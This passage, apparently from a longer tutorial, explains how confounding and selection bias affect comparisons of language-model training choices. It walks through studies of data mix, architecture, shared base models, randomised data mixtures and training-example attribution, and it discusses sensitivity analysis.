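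The researcher can instead compare models within each year. In this example that removes the whole gap, but each year's comparison relies on only two models for one of the architectures. If every 2024 model used the new architecture, positivity would fail and the researcher couldn't compare architectures within that year. The year is also only a rough indicator of the training data. Developers who adopt a new architecture early may also work hardest on their data, and adjusting for the year doesn't remove that difference.

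König and colleagues describe one way to reduce the problem, which is to fine-tune every model on data relevant to the benchmark task before comparing them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this to give older models some of the preparation that newer ones already had. They showed that training on such data is an important reason why newer models need less computing power to reach a given score. But after fine-tuning, the comparison measures how well each model adapts to the task, which may differ from what it learned in pretraining.

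Selective publication also biases these comparisons, because some labs privately test many variants of a model and publish only the best score. If the scores of ten variants differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best will be about 3 points above their average. The training choices that such a lab favours will look better than they are.

### Predicting scores from 92 open models

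Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, recorded features of the architecture and training data of 92 open models from 2019 to 2024, with between 11 million and 110 billion parameters. They included only models trained from scratch. For each benchmark, they used decision trees to predict the models' scores, and tested the predictions on held-out models. They first used only the number of parameters and the amount of training data, then added whichever other features most improved the predictions.

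| Benchmark | Error with size and data quantity only (percentage points) | Error with added features |
|---|---|---|
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 9.51 | 6.85 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 8.08 | 6.93 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 6.04 | 5.10 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 2.75 | 2.29 |

The error fell on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. The p-values are as low as 10⁻²², but they come from repeating the analysis with 50 random seeds on the same 92 models. This rules out a lucky split of the data as the explanation for the improvement, but the improvement might not hold for another set of models.

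The share of computer code in the training data was one of the most informative features. Models with more than about 20–25% code tended to do better on HumanEval and worse on language benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues suggest 15–25% as a compromise. Reading this pattern as causal assumes that models trained on more code didn't differ in other relevant, unrecorded ways. That seems unlikely, since a lab that uses 30% code is probably trying to build a good coding model and may also choose its code more carefully. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably has time and selection effects, and say that causal claims need experiments.

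Some of their features describe a model's output rather than a training choice. Because many developers don't release their training data, Liu and colleagues had each model write thousands of texts from an empty prompt and classified the results. The share of web-like text correlated at 0.92 with the share of web data in models whose records were available, so it is a good indicator of the data mix. Models that produced more web-like text also did worse on TruthfulQA. But the share of web-like text and the TruthfulQA score both measure the finished model's behaviour, so anything in training that affects both could explain the correlation.

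They also corrected for one kind of publication bias, in which noisy results look large and attract attention. After the correction, three architectural choices that became popular during the period had small positive associations with accuracy, between 0.015 and 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. The analysis adjusted only for model size and data quantity, so even these small associations could reflect other changes made in the same years. The correction also can't account for models that nobody released.

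The most direct evidence comes from new 460-million-parameter models that Liu and colleagues trained with different shares of code and web text. About 8% code was best for language tasks alone, and 15–25% balanced language and code well, as the comparison of existing models had suggested. The result for web text was less clear. Accuracy on TruthfulQA followed the expected trend, but a more sensitive measure was slightly better with 50% web text than with 30%. Each run stopped after a tenth of its planned training, so these experiments support causal conclusions only about small models early in training.

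### Comparing models with the same base

Many public models are fine-tuned versions of a few base models. A stronger base raises scores on many benchmarks at once, which can make unrelated abilities look connected. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) treat the base model as a confounder and analyse the models fine-tuned from each base separately. They wanted to know whether improving one ability also improves another, because the answer would help developers decide what to train.

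One study used 4,576 models from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks, of which 3,360 could be traced to the base model they were built from. Its method assumes that a few hidden abilities determine all six scores through the same linear formula for every base model. The abilities may influence one another, and the strength of those influences can differ between base models. For models built from four Llama and Qwen base models, the best description was a chain in which general reasoning influences instruction following, which in turn influences advanced mathematics.

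Differences between the base models help identify the order of the abilities. Within each base model, a standard technique called independent component analysis finds combinations of scores that vary independently. If general reasoning comes first in the chain, the combination that represents it should be the same for every base model, while the combinations for later abilities also include earlier abilities, in proportions that differ between base models. The algorithm tries every ordering and keeps the one that best fits this pattern.

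Even then, the scores don't determine how strong the links between abilities are. Suppose a one-point rise in general reasoning raises instruction following by 0.5 points in Llama's descendants and by 0.8 in Qwen's. We could redefine instruction following by subtracting half of general reasoning from it. The effects would become 0 and 0.3, and the model would fit the scores equally well. The data determine the difference between the two effects, but the size of each depends on how we define the abilities. Jin and colleagues prove that their method finds the correct set of equivalent models when its assumptions hold exactly. They interpret each ability by checking which benchmarks it correlates with.

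The researchers report in a blog post that they repeated the analysis with two more base models. The first ability then became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following, so the first link in the chain is fragile. The link from instruction following to mathematics held up better.

Comparing models with the same base removes one confounder, but the choices of the people who fine-tune them can still confound the results. For example, a team with a large budget may add both better instruction data and better mathematics data. The method requires the separate influences on each ability to be independent within each base. Jin and colleagues allow some dependence and try to minimise it, but only random assignment of fine-tuning data would justify independence by design. The analysis may also miss some relationships between models. The leaderboard's "base model" column often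 names a model that someone had already fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B, so two entries may share earlier fine-tuning as well as their original base.

Jin and colleagues also tested the second link with an intervention. They fine-tuned three base models on about 500 instruction-following examples and saw a "non-negligible" improvement on hard mathematics problems. This experiment is better evidence than the leaderboard, but they suggest that some gains in mathematics after fine-tuning may come from better instruction following rather than better mathematical reasoning. Fine-tuning on 500 examples of another kind would help show whether any brief fine-tuning would have produced the same improvement.

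### Selecting a property or imposing it

A researcher can study a property of training data by finding datasets that already have it or by creating them. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in a controlled setting. They generated training data with probabilistic finite automata, simple machines that move at random between states and emit a symbol at each step. The true probabilities of these automata are known, so the researchers could measure exactly how far a trained model's predictions were from the truth. They asked how this error changes as a chosen symbol or state occurs more often in the training data.

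The automaton is a confounder because it affects both how often a symbol occurs and how hard the data are to learn. Suppose half of all automata are simple and half are complex. Simple ones generate 100 occurrences of a symbol in 90% of datasets and 400 in the other 10%, while complex ones do the reverse. The first two rows of the table show the error for each type of automaton, and the last two show the averages each approach would produce.

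| | Error with 100 occurrences | Error with 400 occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Simple automata | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Complex automata | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Selecting datasets with this count | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Imposing this count on all automata | 0.40 | 0.20 |

More examples halve the error for both types of automaton, but they look harmful when we compare datasets selected by count. This is because most datasets with 100 occurrences come from simple automata, while most with 400 come from complex ones, which have higher error. If we select datasets by count, the average error weights the two types by P(automaton | count), but if we set the count ourselves, it weights them by P(automaton), as the adjustment formula does for task difficulty in the coding log.

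Snæbjarnarson and colleagues developed an algorithm to impose a count. For each state of the automaton, it computes the probability of every possible number of further occurrences. It then adjusts the probability of each step so that the whole dataset contains exactly the required number. Generating datasets until one happened to have the right count would be impractical for unusual counts.

One experiment used 952 random automata with 50 states and ten symbols, and imposed symbol counts on 97 of them. Among datasets selected by how often a symbol occurred, the error rose with the count until about 250 occurrences and then fell. When the count was imposed, the error fell from the start. The automata that naturally produced few occurrences were easier to learn, which explains the misleading rise.

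They then kept the structure of one 40-state automaton fixed and varied only its probabilities. For three of the eight states they plotted, the two approaches' errors differed by about a factor of ten or more at low counts. For another state, the two curves ran nearly parallel. A researcher therefore couldn't measure the bias for one state and use it to correct the rest.

Setting how many times a symbol occurs in a dataset can still change other properties of the data. If the number of strings is fixed, datasets with more occurrences of the symbol will often contain longer strings, so the measured effect may partly come from length. Natural language is harder to control, because researchers would need to label a property such as "contains step-by-step reasoning" before they could count it or set how often it occurs.

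### Choosing data mixtures at random

Researchers can set the properties of real training data too, if they use small models. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAUSALMIX*, fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters 512 times on different mixtures of coding, instruction-following, mathematics, knowledge and safety data. For each run, they sampled a pool of examples, measured its difficulty, complexity and writing quality, and drew the proportions of the five kinds of data at random, independently of the pool. They then trained the model on 100,000 examples from the pool in those proportions and averaged the model's benchmark scores.

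These data come from experiments, though the paper calls the runs "historical". The proportions were drawn at random, so nothing about the pool could have influenced both the mixture and the score. The random draws had therefore already removed the "confounding biases" that Tang and colleagues credit their causal model with isolating. The model is still useful for estimating how the best mixture depends on the pool. They note that the causal interpretation would be weaker if someone had chosen later mixtures based on earlier results.

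CausalMix used the model to choose mixtures for a larger dataset of 800,000 examples, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each mixture. One version calculates the mixture from the estimated effects, and the other searches 100,000 candidates and averages the best.

| Mixture for the larger model | Average on the benchmarks used to develop the method | Average on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
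| Equal mixture | 60.02 | 49.55 |
| CausalMix, calculated | 61.84 | 49.09 |
| CausalMix, search | 62.28 | 47.98 |

CausalMix improved the scores it was designed to improve, but the equal mixture beat both versions of CausalMix and all five competing methods on the other benchmarks. A mixture can therefore have a real effect on the chosen benchmarks without making the model better in general.

Randomisation also doesn't guarantee that results will hold for larger models or other data. Tang and colleagues found that mixtures chosen from the same 512 runs worked well for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on different data, with an average of 66.66 against 63.80 for an equal mixture. König and colleagues report that such extrapolation sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The developers of DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model accurately predicted its performance from runs that used a thousandth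 of the computing power. In other studies, scaling laws stopped holding when the data mix changed, and conclusions about which data to use failed when other training settings changed.

A small experiment can establish cause and effect but can't by itself show that the result carries over to a large model. Comparisons of existing models provide evidence at the scale that matters, but they are confounded, and pooling many model families gives an average effect that may not apply to a particular developer's recipe. When the two methods agree, as they did on the share of code in the training data in Liu and colleagues' study, the conclusion is more believable than it would be from either alone.

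### Two questions about a training example

Developers sometimes want to trace a behaviour to individual training examples instead of a general choice such as the share of code in the data. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that researchers often confuse two versions of this question. One is how much an example would matter on average if developers reshuffled the data and retrained the model. The other is how much that example affected one particular model from a completed training run.

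The answers can be very different because data seen later in training has more influence. Suppose a flawed programming tutorial raises a coding assistant's failure rate by 1 percentage point if it appears in the first nine-tenths of training, and by 11 points if it appears in the last tenth. Averaged over random orders, its effect is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2 points

But if the tutorial came near the end of the deployed assistant's training, it added 11 points to that assistant's failure rate. The average is the right figure for a developer deciding whether to keep the tutorial for the next model, since that model's data will be in a new order, but an investigator explaining the deployed assistant's failures needs the 11-point figure.

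To measure the second effect directly, developers would have to repeat the run without the tutorial, using the same data order and random seeds. Influence functions are meant to make this second run unnecessary by calculating what would happen if the tutorial had slightly less weight. König and colleagues say these functions are accurate for simple models such as linear regression but rest on assumptions that fail for frontier models.

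A developer can also run an experiment within a single training run by choosing at random which documents to include. Comparing the model's behaviour on included and excluded documents shows the average effect of inclusion, and one run can provide thousands of comparisons. However, all the documents affect the same model, so if an excluded article closely resembles an included one, the model will learn about both and the comparison will understate the effect. König and colleagues say this interference between documents has received little attention. The average also doesn't show how much any one document affected the model.

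### Could a deconfounder or sensitivity analysis help?

Training choices are correlated, as the deconfounder requires, and a factor model would probably group models by period or family. But models in the same family usually share a data mix, so adjusting for a substitute confounder that identifies the family leaves no variation from which to estimate the effect of that mix. A substitute that doesn't identify the family may miss much of what makes families different.

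The features also violate the method's assumptions. Some choices affect others, as when developers lower the learning rate because a model is larger. The shares of code, web text and books must add up to 100%, so more of one means less of the others even without a confounder. A factor model could wrongly represent this dependence as a common cause. And 92 related models are few for fitting a complicated factor model and checking it on held-out data.

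Zheng and colleagues' bounds don't require pinpointing the confounder, but they also depend on a factor model. Although a dozen training choices would be enough features to model several hidden confounders, the same violations would make the bounds hard to trust.

Cinelli and Hazlett's method is easier to apply because it works on one feature at a time and needs no factor model. If a regression on 90 models has 80 degrees of freedom and gives a t-value of 4 for the share of code, the robustness value is 36%. This means that a confounder would have to explain 36% of the remaining variation in both code share and scores to account for the whole estimate.

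That figure doesn't reflect how closely the models are related. If the 90 models came from 18 families of five, every model in a family had the same share of code, and the unexplained parts of their scores had a correlation of 0.75 within each family, the true standard error would be about twice the usual one. The t-value would fall from 4 to 2, but the robustness value of the estimate would stay at 36%. As well as allowing for hidden confounding, researchers therefore need to account for families when they calculate the uncertainty.

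Researchers could judge whether 36% is a lot by hiding a recorded choice, such as the share of web text, from the analysis, as Zheng and colleagues did with film budgets. This would work only for models with published data mixes. Developers who keep their data secret may do so because it differs in ways that matter, so hidden confounding among their models could be stronger.
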